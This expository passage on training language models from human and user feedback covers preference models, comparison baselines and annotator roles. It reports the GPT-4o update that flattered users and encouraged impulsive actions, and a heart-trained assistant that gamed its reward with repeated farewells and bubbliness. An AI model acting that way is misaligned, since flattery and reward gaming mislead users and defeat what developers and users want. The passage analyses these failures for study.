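Training people to follow a preference model also doesn't guarantee a better learner. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. A learner can interpret its trainer correctly and still not learn enough if the trainer judges in an uninformative way.

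### Two answers to one prompt

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These steps are now only one part of training. Where a program can check the answer, developers also use the result as reward, so they don't have to interpret a person's judgment.

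In the terms used for Fido's corridor, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the model's whole reply, so people compare segments that are one action long. Developers usually train the model as if nothing followed the reply, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues call this unexplained for chatbots, whose conversations continue over many turns. Their regret model would justify it without any change to the code, because if the fitted function is an advantage, the reply with the highest score is the best one whatever the discount factor.

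This reinterpretation is an argument, not a finding about people who compare chatbot answers. The human evidence for the regret model comes from small grids. Ordinary preference data can't show which model is right, because when each comparison is between two single replies, both models fit the same function to the same choices. Researchers would need people to compare longer stretches of conversation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe developers don't yet widely collect such comparisons.

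One useful property of comparisons doesn't depend on the grid experiments, because it follows from the definition of advantage. Suppose people judge each reply, a or b, against what the model usually produces, as in policy-dependent feedback. The difference between the two judgments is

A(s, a) − A(s, b) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − [Q(s, b) − V(s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The baseline, V(s), cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. For example, suppose one reply is worth 7 and the other 5:

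| Value of the model's usual reply | Advantage of the better reply | Advantage of the worse reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

A user who gives a thumbs-up to any reply better than she has come to expect would, as her expectations rise, approve of both replies at first, then only one, and finally neither. An annotator comparing the two would prefer the same one throughout. Comparison also cancels anything else that raises or lowers both judgments equally, such as a generous annotator or a cheerful topic. Pref-GUIDE's comparisons pair different moments in a session, so they are not guaranteed to cancel these effects.

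A thumbs-up on its own depends partly on how good a reply the user expected. This does no harm if the learner only compares replies to the same prompt and everyone applies the same standard. But a reward model usually has to combine reactions from different people at different times, so it could overrate a style that was common when users expected little.

Comparisons can still be unreliable in other ways. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped 200 of their choices. Even participants who later described the trick had missed most of the swaps. The original choices may not have been arbitrary, since a person can choose carefully and then fail to notice that the answer has changed, and some people who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A more direct sign of weak preferences is that participants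 agreed with the labels in an existing dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

### When the value of a reply depends on what comes next

Cancelling V(s) still leaves Q(s, a), which includes everything that happens after the reply. Suppose a user describes a vague problem. The model can give a passable answer worth 5, which ends the conversation, or first ask a question that is worth nothing in itself. If the model makes good use of the user's response, the conversation will be worth 8, and otherwise only 3. Asking is better by 3 for a capable model and worse by 2 for a weak one, so the right choice depends on the model's policy, even though both replies follow the same prompt.

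The same thing can happen when an AI agent works on a long task. A coding agent might choose between a small repair and a complete rewrite, and the rewrite makes sense only if the agent can finish it. Preferences people formed while watching an older agent could therefore be wrong for a newer one.

The regret model avoids this problem by assuming that people imagine the best possible continuation, so Q* doesn't depend on the current learner. But annotators might imagine what the current learner would do next, or not think about the continuation at all. We can't tell from the grid experiments which continuation, if any, annotators imagine when they compare chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related model by Marklund and Van Roy (2024) that doesn't assume the best continuation, but they didn't test it.

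### Thumbs and hearts as reward

Companies have to pay annotators for comparisons, but users react to a chatbot's messages for free. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one of these reactions, the heart that a user can attach to a message, to train Meta's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

The lack of a reaction contains almost no information when reactions are so rare. If good messages get a heart 0.2% of the time and poor ones 0.05%, then by the reasoning behind SABL, a heart multiplies the odds that a message is good by 4, while the lack of one multiplies them by 0.9985. To make better use of the rare hearts, Han and colleagues built a set of a million examples in which 10% of the messages had a heart, and trained a model to predict which messages would get one.

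They then trained three versions of the assistant, all with separate rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). The predicted heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%.

It also became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like them. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the heart reward, the assistant began repeating phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often sent hearts when ending a conversation, and may have been thanking the assistant for all of it. The training data credited the heart to the final message, which made farewells look valuable. COACH's robot had a separate +4 button for rewarding a whole performance,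 but a chatbot's heart doesn't show whether the user is rewarding one message or the whole conversation.

A later project at Meta used users' reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team improved a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. The team found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so it used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to select examples for further training. Seven of the eight models it released during live tests increased engagement. The team still considers how to use such reactions in reinforcement learning an open problem.

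In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

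A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, since it can favour agreeable answers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the update was the company's first use of thumbs ratings as an additional reward and considered it risky.

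We can't tell from this how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A shifting baseline is unlikely to be the main explanation. OpenAI also looks at side-by-side preferences in its trials before a release, and the trial of this update suggested that users liked it. Someone who enjoys flattery may well choose the more flattering of two answers, so comparisons might not have solved the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

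### Were these users teaching?

Sophie's trainers wanted her to bake a cake, and they earned more if she could do it alone. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may have no target policy in mind and may simply have enjoyed the answer. In that case, the thumbs-up is closer to a reward than to a message about how the model should behave. A reward-maximising learner would be correct to treat it that way, but would then maximise the user's immediate enjoyment, which may not be what the user or the company wants in the long run.

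People may also judge differently when they know they are teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed a learning system would use them. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. The Tetris trainers showed no such difference, though that test was weak. A chatbot user who doesn't think about training has no reason to adjust their answers this way.

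Paid annotators at least know that their job is to judge answers, but it isn't always clear whose standards they should apply. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles they could have:

| Role | What annotators contribute | Whom to choose | What disagreement with the designers means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgment, applied to more cases | People who judge as the designers would | The designers can overrule the annotator |
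| Evidence | Information about a fact or about a community's views | Experts for facts, usually a representative sample for views | The designers have a reason to reconsider |
| Authority | A decision on behalf of the public | A random or representative sample | The designers have a reason to accept the decision |

The extension role is closest to the teaching that action-signalling learners assume, except that the target policy is the company's. Coyne finds this role in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for annotation work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classifies as the evidence role.

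The annotators' role affects how a learner should treat disagreement among them. If they are extending the designers' judgment, an unusual label is probably a mistake, like the errors that Advise allows for. But if they represent a divided public, the label may accurately reflect a minority's view, which averaging would hide. Instructions often leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they couldn't tell whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own.

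Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users fit these roles poorly. Most users don't know the company's rules, so they can't extend its judgment. They also choose whether to rate, so those who do are not a representative sample with authority to decide for everyone. Their ratings are mainly evidence of whether they liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether, for example, its medical advice was correct.

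Coyne recommends collecting and using judgments of different qualities separately. Users' reactions could then influence a chatbot's tone without rewarding it for agreeing with their mistaken beliefs, though the two might be hard to separate in practice. Coyne leaves open whether confusion between the roles helps to explain sycophancy. A company could begin to find out by asking users both whether they liked an answer and whether the assistant should answer that way in future.
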